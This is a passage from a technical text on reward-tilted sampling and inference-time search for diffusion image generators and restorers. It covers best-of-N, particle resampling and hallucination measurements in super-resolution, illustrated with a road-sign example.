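$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

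The first term of $J(q)$ does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q=p^*$, so the *tilted distribution* $p^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains this proof.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Their argument is about language models, but it works for any generator. If the rewards are shifted so that none is above zero, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ can be treated as the probability that the image $x$ passes a test. The generator is then the prior, "this image passed" is the evidence, and $p^*$ is the posterior.

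This also gives a literal search procedure, rejection sampling. The sampler draws an image from the generator, keeps it with probability $e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. The kept images follow $p^*$ exactly. This procedure leaves the generator unchanged and uses the human feedback only to decide which images to keep.

The formula also shows that feedback can't add an image the generator never produces, because if $p(x)=0$, then $p^*(x)=0$ however high the reward. The tilt also leaves the relative odds of two images with the same reward unchanged. A reward that doesn't depend on the number on a sign can therefore correct that number only by accident, through some other feature that tends to go with it.

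Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution $p^*$ from sampling from it. A system can fail because the reward describes the wrong thing or because the search doesn't get close to $p^*$. More computation helps only with a poor search, and it can make the result worse if the reward is wrong.

### Restoration has the same form

The posterior for an inverse problem with Gaussian noise is already a tilted distribution, with $\beta=1$ and the reward

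$$r(x)=-\frac{\|y-A(x)\|^2}{2s^2}$$

which is the log-likelihood of the measurement, up to a constant. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, a tutorial, treat inverse problems, conditioning on a class and reward maximisation as three cases of this one target. One practical difference is that the camera's noise level fixes the strength of the tilt in restoration, whereas with human preferences the developer has to choose $\beta$.

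The equivalence also runs the other way, because some rewards amount to measurements. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, take a network $\phi$ that summarises an image as a list of features, and consider a reward for being close to a reference image $x^*$ in those features:

$$r(x)=-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\|^2$$

Tilting by this reward gives the same distribution as conditioning on a noisy reading of the features, where $\lambda$ is the precision of the reading. Computing the reward on pixels pulled samples towards the reference picture itself, while using features from CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space, produced varied pictures with similar content. The choice of features therefore determines which differences between images the reward can penalise.

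A restorer can add rewards for several pieces of evidence. Farahbakhsh, Kunde and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction*, start from the measurement and tilt further by a reward $r(x;s)$ for agreement with side information $s$, such as a caption or another photograph of the same person. The result is the true posterior given both $y$ and $s$ exactly when

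$$\frac{r(x;s)}{\beta}=\log p(s\mid x)+\text{constant}$$

for every image $x$. The reward therefore has to say how probable the side information would be if $x$ were the true scene. The networks they use as rewards approximately meet this condition, by their own measurements.

A reward trained on people's preferences need not meet that condition. Its score for a picture of a sign may reflect sharpness, composition or colour, which provide little evidence of the number on the real road sign.

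### What different rewards do to the road sign

In the road-sign example, the generator draws "30" with probability 0.40 and "80" with probability 0.60, and the true number is "30". Suppose that a reward gives "30" a score 1 higher than "80", and that $\beta=0.5$. Each "30" then gets $e^{1/0.5}=e^2\approx7.39$ times its former weight relative to each "80":

$$p^*(30)=\frac{0.40\times7.39}{0.40\times7.39+0.60}\approx0.83$$

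Reversing the reward lowers the probability of "30" to $0.40/(0.40+0.60\times7.39)\approx0.08$. A reward that depends only on agreement with the thumbnail is the same for both numbers, so the probability of "30" stays at 0.40.

The reward favouring "30" helps with this sign, but it is not a good reward overall, because the true number is "80" in 60% of thumbnails of this kind. The table also shows how often a restorer produces the wrong number when it applies each reward to every such thumbnail and samples from the tilted distribution.

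| What earns the extra point | Probability of "30" for this sign | Wrong number across all such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no tilt) | 0.40 | 48% |
| Agreement with the thumbnail | 0.40 | 48% |
| "30", always | 0.83 | 57% |
| "80", always | 0.08 | 42% |
| A sign that looks new | 0.30 | 46% |
| The number a witness reports (here "30") | 0.83 | 21% |

The witness in the last row is a driver who passed the sign and reads such numbers correctly 88% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, a lead of 1 point gives the driver's reading the right weight, since $0.88/0.12\approx7.4$. For this sign, using this witness has the same effect as using the reward that always favours "30", but across all signs it gives an error rate of 21% instead of 57%. You can't tell the two apart from a single corrected picture.

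The row for new-looking signs assumes that 70% of the generator's "80" signs look new but only 40% of its "30" signs do, and that the thumbnail is too blurred to show wear. The reward does not depend on the number, yet it lowers the probability of the true "30" from 0.40 to 0.30. The overall error rate falls slightly because the tilt happens to favour the more common number.

### Best-of-N

Rejection sampling becomes very slow when good images are rare or $\beta$ is small. The most common substitute is best-of-N, which draws a fixed number of images and keeps the one with the highest reward:

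```
BEST-OF-N(c, N)
    for i = 1, ..., N:
        x[i] ← new image from the generator, given c
        s[i] ← r(c, x[i])
    return the x[i] with the largest s[i]
```

The method needs only the final scores, so it can use any reward, including a person's ratings of the images. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) reports that image systems typically use a multimodal language model fine-tuned to score images, and that much of the literature counts the denoising steps but not the computation needed to run this model.

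In the road-sign example, a perfect judge who knows the true number finds a "30" unless all eight candidates read "80". Best-of-8 therefore succeeds with probability $1-0.6^8\approx0.98$. If the generator draws "30" only once in a thousand images, the same judge succeeds with probability $1-0.999^8\approx0.008$, and reaching 0.98 would take about 3,900 candidates.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the result. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a random image scores no higher than $x$, and $F^-(x)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. With finitely many possible outputs and no ties, the probability of returning $x$ is

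$$p_N(x)=F(x)^N-F^-(x)^N$$

This is never more than $N\,p(x)$, so best-of-8 can make an image at most eight times as likely. A tilt has no such fixed limit. A tilt with $\beta\approx0.22$ matches the 0.98 of best-of-8 on the ordinary sign, but on the one-in-a-thousand sign it would raise the probability of "30" to about 0.08, ten times as high as best-of-8 does. Best-of-N also uses only the ranking of the images, so doubling every reward doesn't change its results, though it does strengthen a tilt.

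Many papers had stated that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the original generator equals $\log N-(N-1)/N$. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_N\,\|\,p)\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

If every image is individually improbable and there are no ties, the density of the winner is $N F(x)^{N-1}$ times the original density, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the bound exactly. Ties lower the divergence. For $N=8$, the bound is about 1.2 nats, but the true divergence is 0.82 nats for a judge that scores only the number on the sign, because many images tie. For that judge, the divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/0.4)\approx0.92$ nats however large $N$ is, while the bound grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a more general proof of the bound, which according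 to Beirami and colleagues also covers continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models.

Pinsker's inequality is informative at 1.2 nats, unlike at the 1,360 nats in the likelihood example. It implies that best-of-8 can't change the share of images with any given property by more than 78 percentage points, whatever the reward. This is only a weak limit on the damage to properties the reward ignores.

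### Steering while the image forms

Best-of-N spends a full generation on every candidate, including those that go wrong early. Diffusion models make it possible to intervene sooner, because they build an image in many steps. To do this well, a search has to estimate how much reward a half-finished image $x_t$ is likely to earn. Uehara and colleagues define its *soft value* as

$$V_t(x_t)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_t\right]$$

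where the average is over all the finished images $x_0$ that the generator might still produce from $x_t$. Reweighting each denoising step by the soft value of its result,

$$p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\propto p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,e^{V_{t-1}(x_{t-1})/\beta}$$

produces final images that follow $p^*$ exactly. The trouble is that nobody can compute $V_t$ in general. The usual shortcut takes the network's estimate of the finished image, $\hat x_0$, and scores that instead.

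Particle resampling uses these scores to decide which candidates to continue. It runs several candidates, called particles, side by side, and periodically replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones. The version below follows the Feynman–Kac steering algorithm of Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, with the generator's own denoising step as the way to propose new states:

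```
PARTICLE-RESAMPLING(c, K, β, checkpoints)      # checkpoints include step 0
    for i = 1, ..., K:
        x[i] ← random noise
        old[i] ← 0
    for t = T, T−1, ..., 1:
        for i = 1, ..., K:
            x[i] ← one random denoising step from x[i], given c
        if t−1 is a checkpoint:
            for i = 1, ..., K:
                new[i] ← r(c, estimated finished image for x[i])
                w[i] ← exp((new[i] − old[i]) / β)
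            draw K indices with replacement, with odds proportional to w
            keep the particles with those indices, and copy their new scores to old
    return x[1], ..., x[K]
```

Each weight depends on how much the score has changed since the last checkpoint. Along any surviving path, the changes add up to the final reward, so the weights multiply to $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$, the factor in the tilted distribution. Singhal and colleagues also try other weights, such as the highest score so far, because weights based only on improvement favor particles that are still improving over one that reached the maximum reward early.

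For example, suppose at the first checkpoint three of eight particles have settled on "30", with a score of 1, and five on "80", with a score of 0. At $\beta=0.5$ the weights are 7.39 and 1, so on average 6.5 of the eight particles will read "30" after resampling. If all eight have already settled on "80", resampling has no "30" to copy.

The copies diverge only if later steps add randomness, which is a difficulty for flow models because they usually follow a deterministic path. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the method to them and describes both a deterministic step and a randomised one. Other variants resample within small groups of particles so that a single particle with a high early score can't replace all the rest.

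If the reward is differentiable, a developer can push the image directly towards higher reward. Uehara and colleagues show that, for small steps, sampling from the reweighted denoising step is approximately the same as moving its mean by

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\beta}\,\nabla V_t(x_t)$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise added at that step. Diffusion posterior sampling does this with the measurement's log-likelihood as the reward. A gradient can steer a single sample, so it doesn't depend on a good candidate turning up by chance. But Farahbakhsh and colleagues call purely gradient-guided diffusion brittle, because it can amplify early errors and carry the image away from anything the generator would normally draw. They prefer to search, which also works with rewards that have no gradient.

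### Searching the starting noise, or training the weights

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the finished image, so we can search over images by searching over noise. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. Random search, or best-of-N, tries independent noises and keeps the best. Zero-order search starts from one noise, tries $N$ others at a fixed distance from it, moves to the best and repeats. Search over paths stops partway through denoising, adds fresh noise to the promising candidates, and continues from the best results.

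Zero-order search is hill climbing on the reward and does not use $\beta$. Its small steps keep it near its starting point for a while, which Ma and colleagues hoped would reduce overfitting to the reward. With enough iterations, however, it moves toward a local maximum of the reward rather than producing a sample from $p^*$.

All of these methods repeat the search for every image. Training does the search once, by changing the generator's weights so that an ordinary sample already resembles a draw from $p^*$. Korbak and colleagues equate this with variational inference, which fits a parametric distribution to a posterior. By the identity above, raising $J(q)$ is the same as lowering $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^*)$.

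Liang and colleagues describe three common training methods. PPO treats the series of denoising steps as a sequence of decisions and makes those that led to above-average reward more likely. GRPO does the same but compares each image with others from the same group. DPO skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the tilted distribution gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)}+\beta\log Z$, and putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the trained generator $q_\theta$ in place of $p^*$, cancels the unknown $Z$:

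$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(x^+)}{p(x^+)}-\beta\log\frac{q_\theta(x^-)}{p(x^-)}\right)$$

Diffusion models don't provide these densities exactly, so their version of DPO substitutes likelihood bounds computed from the denoising errors.

Jiang and colleagues train generators that produce an image in a single step, for which no likelihood is available. For each prompt, they generate 24 candidates, rank them by reward and form 12 pairs of winners and losers. In a space of image features, they then move the generator's outputs towards winners, away from losers and back towards the outputs of a frozen copy of the original generator. The "drifting" in their title refers to these movements, not to semantic drift. The trained generator still produces each image in one step.

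### Where practice departs from the tilted distribution

A finite search can fall far short of its target distribution. Particle resampling converges to $p^*$ only as the number of particles grows without limit. In their main image experiments, Singhal and colleagues used four particles, five points in their resampling schedule and $\lambda=10$, where their $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$. At that strength, an image that scores 1 higher should get about 22,000 times the weight, and selection among four candidates cannot reproduce that ratio. In practice, a particle that leads by a few tenths of a point replaces the others, which makes the method close to greedy selection.

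Value estimates are least accurate early on, when the image's overall content is still undecided. Suppose a noisy image of a sign will become "30" with probability 0.4 and "80" with probability 0.6, with rewards of 1 and 0. Its soft value at $\beta=0.5$ is $0.5\log(0.4\times7.39+0.6)\approx0.63$. The estimated finished image $\hat x_0$ is an average of the two possibilities, so the reward model scores a blurred image. If the reward were linear in the pixels, that image would score 0.40, the average reward. *VaLoP* (2026) finds the corresponding gradient shortcut exact in this ideal linear case. A real reward model might well give the unreadable sign a score of 0, the same as a definite "80", and the search would then discard a candidate that had a 0.4 probability of being right.

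*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) and *Reward Score Matching* (2026) both report that such shortcuts are unreliable at high noise. The alternative is to finish several images from each noisy state and average their exponentiated rewards. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that this removes the approximation bias but takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Many fine-tuning methods use the same estimates, so training doesn't avoid the problem. *Reward Score Matching* shows that apparently different methods differ mainly in how they estimate the effect of value on each step.

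Some targets are hard to reach even with a perfect generator. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, prove that a diffusion model can be tilted efficiently by any linear reward, by evaluating the model at shifted inputs. But tilting can be intractable when the reward penalises the square of a single linear measurement, as a restorer does when fitting $y$. Their proof uses a generator that outputs random strings of $+1$ and $-1$, and a reward that heavily penalises any string whose weighted sum is not zero. Sampling from the tilted distribution would solve the NP-hard partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The construction needs exponentially large penalties, so it doesn't show that ordinary photographs are this difficult. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*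 (2026) extends the positive results to convex rewards that depend on only a few dimensions, but a measurement's log-likelihood is concave, so these results don't cover it.

Errors in the reward matter more as the tilt gets stronger. Karczewski and colleagues compare the tilt by a reward $r$ with the tilt by an approximation $\hat r$. If the two are jointly Gaussian over the generator's images, the divergence between the tilted distributions is

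$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[r-\hat r]}{2\beta^2}$$

once $\beta$ is written explicitly. A reward model whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 therefore costs 0.08 nats at $\beta=0.5$ but 2 nats at $\beta=0.1$, at which point Pinsker's inequality no longer guarantees anything about the images.

Training can also take a generator outside the range of images it originally produced. An exact KL penalty would rule this out, because it is infinite for any distribution that puts probability where $p$ has none. But developers usually have to estimate the penalty from samples, velocities or features, and the estimate can miss some departures. The network may also be unable to represent $p^*$, in which case the direction of the divergence matters. Reward training minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, which heavily penalises images that $p^*$ makes improbable but penalises missing clusters only lightly,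 whereas likelihood training favours covering every cluster. If $p^*$ consisted of two equal, well-separated bell curves, a single bell curve could match one and miss the other with a divergence of only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

Without a KL term, the objective is just $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]$ and is no longer equivalent to Bayesian inference. Any probability on an image that scores below the maximum lowers the objective, so if one image $x^*$ has the highest reward, the optimal generator produces $x^*$ every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that it isn't caused by poor exploration. Singhal and colleagues note that some methods for fine-tuning image generators maximise reward without the penalty, although in practice a developer may stop training long before the optimum.

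Setting $\beta$ to zero also differs from making it very small. Suppose every image of a "30" ties for the highest reward. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $p^*$ approaches the generator's own distribution restricted to "30" signs, so the images still look like photographs and vary. At $\beta=0$, every distribution over top-scoring images maximizes the objective, including one that always produces the same unrealistic pattern, which the reward model classifies as "30".

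Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a single answer may be enough for tasks such as translation, but point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. This is useful in restoration too, even if the user wants only one answer. If a restorer returns "30" in 83% of its samples and "80" in the rest, the user can see that the number is in doubt. After the distribution collapses, every sample shows the same number, whether or not it is right.

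## Measurements of what trained generators score highly and invent

A search over a generator's outputs needs a score, and a diffusion model already has one in the probability density it assigns to each image. The images with the highest density are blurred, blank or cartoon-like rather than faithful, so a developer can't avoid collecting human feedback just by searching for them. Other studies measure how much restoration models invent by comparing restored images with the true scene.

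### What the densest images look like

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that leans towards high density. An ordinary random sampler runs the equation

$$dx=\left[f(t)\,x-g(t)^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x)\right]dt+g(t)\,dW$$

from high noise to low, where $f$ and $g$ come from the noise schedule, the gradient points towards denser images and $dW$ is fresh randomness. Their sampler follows this equation down to a chosen noise level and then drops the random term. (The usual deterministic sampler has no random term either, but it halves the gradient term to compensate, so in theory it still draws from the same distribution.) If the data were Gaussian, the new sampler would end very close to the most probable clean image given the noisy one. For real images this is only an approximation, because the exact calculation would make each step roughly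 400,000 times as expensive for a 256×256 picture.

The approximation was good enough to find images far denser than any that ordinary sampling returned. On CIFAR-10, at every noise level they tried, none of 512 ordinary samples was as probable as the sampler's result. The table gives the average negative log-density in bits per value, so lower numbers mean denser images. (The numbers can be negative because a density can exceed 1.)

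| Training images | Ordinary samples | Densest setting tried |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Churches, 256×256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |
| Faces (FFHQ), 256×256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |

For the faces, the gap of 5.02 bits per value comes to about 987,000 bits per image. The sampler found blank images when it dropped the random term at high noise, cartoon-like drawings when it did so at moderate noise, and blurry pictures at low noise. The training sets contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which works on latents, produced similar drawings and blurry pictures even when the prompt began with "A photo of".

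Karczewski and colleagues then blurred 192 test photographs of faces to different degrees. Blurring always raised the density, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images at seven blur strengths (including none), the density had a 97% correlation with how small the image's PNG file was. Blurring changes both quantities, so it must account for much of that correlation, which would probably be weaker among undistorted photographs. Their explanation is that the density mostly reflects how many independent ways an image can vary locally, and a blurred or flat region has few.

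Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, tested likelihood as a filter on ordinary samples. They generated 12,000 ImageNet images with a diffusion model and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood. The selected images tended to be simple, with clean backgrounds. Their Fréchet Inception distance (FID) was 11.86, slightly worse than the 11.31 of a random selection.

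Their own filter worked better, bringing the FID down to 10.14. It regenerates each image from the same noise with slightly perturbed network weights and measures how much the image's CLIP features change. When they measured the change in pixels instead, the filter was again too sensitive to backgrounds, so measuring in pixels seems to be a large part of the problem.

One mathematical reason to expect this is that density means probability per unit of volume, so stretching or squeezing the space of images can change which image is densest without changing the probability that a sign reads "30". Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, had already found that a diffusion model's likelihood estimates disagreed with human judgement and with several other measures of density. They instead measured density by fitting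 a Gaussian to each class in the feature space of an image classifier. By that measure, ordinary samples from the model had nearly the same spread of densities as real images.

### Why dense images are not typical

The most probable image can be one that practically never occurs. Suppose every photograph of a certain wall is the same smooth picture plus independent Gaussian grain in each of its 196,608 values. The smooth picture is the most probable photograph, because the density is highest where the grain is zero. Ordinary grain lowers the log-density by half the sum of the squared grain values (measured in standard deviations), which is about 98,300 nats and varies by only about 300 between photographs. Yet practically every photograph has ordinary grain, because there are vastly more ways to have it than to have almost none. In Blau and Michaeli's digit experiment, blank images came out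 as most probable for a similar reason.

Sampling from the distribution therefore returns grainy photographs, while searching for the densest image returns the smooth one. The blurs and cartoons are strong evidence against seeking the most probable image, but they provide little evidence about ordinary sampling, which never produced them in practice. Karczewski and colleagues started from an earlier proposal that guidance, a common way of sharpening samples, works by avoiding images of very low density, and they conclude that a good sampler must also avoid very high densities.

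Density is also unsuitable as a reward, by the same arithmetic. Tilting a generator by $r(x)=\log p(x)$ gives a distribution proportional to $p(x)^{1+1/\beta}$. For the wall, this divides the variance of the grain by $1+1/\beta$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the grain falls to 30% of its normal strength without making the picture more correct. Density also wouldn't help much in choosing between two readings of a sign. In the road-sign example, "80" leads "30" by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.4$ nats, which is negligible compared with differences of 300 nats in the grain.

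### What super-resolution models invent

*Hallucination Score* defines a hallucination as content that the low-resolution input rules out, or that differs from the true image in a way a person would find anomalous. A distorted face counts as a hallucination, but new brickwork that nobody would notice is acceptable.

Eleven people rated 276 images for hallucinations on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means none. The images were 92 photographs, each enlarged by three diffusion-based systems (PASD, SeeSR and StableSR), and the raters could see both the low-resolution input and the true image. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, received the same input, true image and enlarged image, with instructions to give a score and a reason and not to count blur or missing detail as hallucinations.

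The prompt is stricter than the definition about a crisp "80" in place of a "30", because it lists badly wrong text among the errors that deserve a 1. GPT-4o is also given the true "30", so it would probably lower the score if it detected the difference.

GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human score by about as much as individual raters' scores did. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and that average was 0.54, but the sample is small, so the paper treats this figure as only indicative. Six repeated runs on 3,000 images gave nearly the same scores. GPT-4o's scoring seems good enough for comparing systems over thousands of images, but a single score could easily be wrong.

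In the same paper, GPT-4o then scored 3,000 enlargements from each of four systems for hallucination. The fourth system, Swin2SR, is a regression model that predicts one answer instead of sampling. GPT-4o gave scores of 1 or 2, which indicate considerable or significant hallucination, to 56.5% of PASD's images, 37.9% of SeeSR's, 24.9% of StableSR's and 19.3% of Swin2SR's.

The paper reports how well easier-to-compute measures track this score across all 12,000 images combined. A positive correlation in the table means that images that score well on closeness, quality or sharpness tend to have fewer hallucinations.

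| Measure | What it looks at | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, intermediate layers | closeness to the true image in features | 0.35 |
| DINO, intermediate layers | the same, with a network trained on images alone | 0.32 |
| Squared error | closeness to the true image in pixels | 0.25 |
| LPIPS | closeness in features sensitive to texture | 0.17 |
| DISTS | closeness in structure and texture | 0.02 |
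| Sharpness | the output alone | −0.22 |
| MUSIQ | quality of the output alone | −0.23 |

MUSIQ is a network that predicts how good people will think an image looks, without comparing it to the true scene. Its correlation is negative, so outputs it scored higher tended to contain somewhat more hallucination. A developer who chose among enlargements by MUSIQ alone would probably favor invented detail. Squared error tracks hallucination better than LPIPS does, plausibly because blurry outputs have low squared error and few noticeable inventions. Even the CLIP features track it only weakly, with correlations from 0.30 on StableSR's outputs to 0.46 on PASD's.

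Bicubic enlargement, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby known ones, had the best average Hallucination Score, 4.67. It has no learned prior, so it can't add a window or a face, and the scoring prompt does not count blur against it. Its images are poor, with a MUSIQ score of 19.9 against 65.9 for StableSR. A search that maximised the Hallucination Score alone would therefore tend to favour blur. The paper's method for training generators on features that track the score also includes a reward for quality.

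But blur alone doesn't explain the ranking. Swin2SR's images are also far less sharp than the diffusion systems' images, yet its average of 3.38 is barely above StableSR's 3.36. A regression model can evidently produce wrong detail too, though less often than SeeSR or PASD.

### Errors that only the true image reveals

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations into two types by whether a viewer needs the true image to see them. Type I hallucinations are visible artefacts, such as half a pair of glasses, which people can often spot in the output alone. Type II hallucinations are details that look reasonable but disagree with the true scene, such as the crisp "80".

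They trace both types to diffusion posterior sampling, in which the generator's move at each step can introduce content before the correction towards the measurement is applied. Where the measurement provides little information, the correction removes little of that content. They therefore changed the generator's move but not the network's weights or the correction rule. Their sampler takes a small step opposite to the proposed move, uses the network to compute a new proposal from there, and applies that proposal at the original point. This is meant to reduce reliance on moves that change a lot when the starting point changes slightly.

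Three readers per image compared the two samplers' reconstructions of 1,000 face photographs. They chose the more faithful reconstruction, first without seeing the true image and then with it. The table shows the number of images on which a majority preferred each sampler, with the modified sampler's count first.

| Task | Without the true image | With the true image | FID, original → modified |
|---|---|---|---|
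| Filling a square hole | 68 to 6 | 102 to 10 | 45.4 → 50.4 |
| Removing Gaussian blur | 7 to 6 | 25 to 4 | 33.5 → 36.6 |
| Removing motion blur | 2 to 4 | 23 to 5 | 35.9 → 39.1 |

For both kinds of blur, readers had no clear preference until they saw the true face. A preference model that is given only the reconstruction lacks the true face too. Differences showed up most often in the hole, probably because it covers a quarter of the picture and the measurement contains no direct information about its contents.

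FID became worse on all three tasks, even though readers who had the true image preferred the new reconstructions and the pixel error fell. FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't penalise a realistic face for belonging to the wrong person. The perception-distortion tradeoff would also predict this pattern if the new sampler simply moved towards the average of the possible faces, and Jin and colleagues say its images can look slightly smoother. The study doesn't distinguish that explanation from a more specific improvement in faithfulness.

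The gains are small in absolute terms. Between 888 and 994 of the 1,000 images in each comparison had no majority for either sampler, though a tie can also mean that both samplers got the face equally wrong. On a broader set of ImageNet pictures, readers given the true image favoured the modified sampler by 8 to 3 for Gaussian blur and 20 to 16 for holes, and the original sampler by 6 to 5 for motion blur. None of these differences is statistically significant.

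### Whether the measurement can tell the alternatives apart

The same restorer can be reliable with one measurement and unreliable with another. In *Measurement Geometry and Design for Trustworthy Generative Inverse Problems*, Jin, Li and Li (2026) demonstrate this on handwritten digits by keeping the generator and sampler fixed and varying only which rows of pixels the sampler was given. Given every fourth row, it restored some digits correctly but turned a 9 into a convincing 7. The 7 matched the visible rows, which didn't show whether the loop of the 9 was closed.

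Their measure of this risk considers small changes to the true image $x$ that would leave it plausible. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span those changes, and let $A$ be the measurement. Then

$$\alpha=\sigma_{\min}(AU)$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. In other words, $\alpha$ is the least that the measurement can change when the image moves one unit in a plausible direction. If $\alpha$ is zero, some plausible change is invisible to the measurement, at least for small steps.

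In the simplest case, the reconstruction $\hat x$ differs from $x$ only in plausible directions and the prior doesn't prefer $\hat x$ to the truth. The error then satisfies

$$\|\hat x-x\|\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt{\|e\|^2+\varepsilon}}{\alpha}$$

where $e$ is the measurement noise and $\varepsilon$ is how far the solver stops short of its optimum. The numerator limits how much the noise-free measurements of $\hat x$ and $x$ can differ, because the solver has to fit the data about as well as the truth does. Dividing by $\alpha$ converts that difference into a distance between images. With noise of size 0.1 and a perfect solver, the bound is 0.4 when $\alpha=0.5$ but 20 when $\alpha=0.01$.

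Across many choices of seven rows, estimates of $\alpha$ correlated with the reconstruction error at −0.48. An average over plausible directions correlated more strongly, at about −0.6, so it predicts typical error better than the single worst direction does. Neither measure explains most of the variation in error.

The bound is also local, as the paper acknowledges. The bound assumes that the reconstruction is close to the true image, but images of a "30" and an "80" may form separate clusters with no plausible images between them. Every small change to a "30" could then alter its thumbnail, yet the thumbnail could still be insufficient to tell the "30" from an "80".

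The paper also uses the idea to choose which rows to measure. After seeing seven rows, the system generates several reconstructions, finds the directions in which they differ, and picks four more rows that best reveal those differences as side information. The average error was 0.150, compared with 0.203 for the better of two evenly spaced patterns of eleven rows.

The improvements on scans were smaller. For simulated X-ray tomography of the digits, choosing angles adaptively reduced the error by 3–4% compared with evenly spaced angles. On 100 magnetic resonance images, the adaptive method reduced the error by 6% compared with the best standard pattern. These figures measure overall error, not how often a digit was reconstructed as a different one. The method also depends on the samples differing when the answer is uncertain. If reward training had made every sample show "80", the system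 would have had no basis for measuring the number again.

### Objective, data or ambiguity

An invented detail can come from the training objective, the training data or ambiguity in the measurement, and the finished image rarely shows which. PASD scored worse than SeeSR for hallucination, but the two systems differ in several ways, including their text descriptions of the input, their samplers and their number of sampling steps. Some photographs also seem to be harder for every system. Across photographs, the scores of different diffusion systems had an average correlation of 0.34 with each other, and their correlation with Swin2SR's scores was 0.31. Ambiguous inputs would produce this pattern, but so would scenes that are rare in all the training sets or that GPT-4o scores harshly.

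The experiments with handwritten digits and with faces are more informative because each changes one part of the system. Changing which rows were visible changed the errors, so the measurement matters. Changing the sampler's move affected faithfulness even with the same weights and measurements. Neither experiment retrained the generator, so neither can separate the effects of its loss from those of its data.

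Even a count of errors on a known ambiguity may not show whether a generator is flawed, or why. In the road-sign example, a perfect posterior sampler gets 48% of the signs wrong. A flawed generator that draws "30" and "80" equally often gets 50% wrong, and an auditor would need about 2,500 signs for those rates to differ by two standard errors. The equal odds could come from a training set with too many "30" signs or from a loss that failed to teach the network the right odds. To find out which, a developer would have to train several generators, varying the loss and the training images separately.

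## Experiments that search the outputs of an unchanged generator

Retraining a generator several times to find out why it drifts takes a lot of computation. An experiment that needs less keeps the weights fixed, generates more candidates than usual, and uses a reward to choose among them or steer them. Because the weights don't change, any improvement must come from the reward and the extra computation during generation.

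### Searching with a second photograph

Farahbakhsh and colleagues restored damaged photographs of faces using another photograph of the same person as side information. They randomly chose two pictures of each person from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, damaged one and kept the other as the reference. Their generator was trained on a different dataset. They computed the reward with AdaFace, a face-recognition network that turns a face into a list of numbers representing identity. The reward was higher when the restored face's numbers were closer to those of the reference.

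An existing solver did the restoration. In the main experiments, this was diffusion posterior sampling with 1,000 denoising steps. The search runs eight copies of the solver as particles and resamples them at set intervals. Each time, it scores each particle's estimated face against the reference. Within each group of competing particles, it keeps the highest scorer and overwrites the rest with copies of it, instead of drawing the survivors at random. After the last step, it returns the image with the highest reward.

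*Greedy search* puts all eight particles in one group and selects every 16 steps. If the interval is longer than the whole run, only the final selection remains and the method becomes best-of-8.

*Recursive fork-join search* adds smaller contests. All eight particles compete every 16 steps, two groups of four compete every 8 steps, and four pairs compete every 4 steps. When contests coincide, only the largest takes place. For $N$ particles and a base interval of $B$ steps, the group size at step $t$ is

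$$g_t=\frac{N}{2^{j}}$$

where $j$ is the smallest whole number, starting from zero, for which $B/2^j$ divides $t$.

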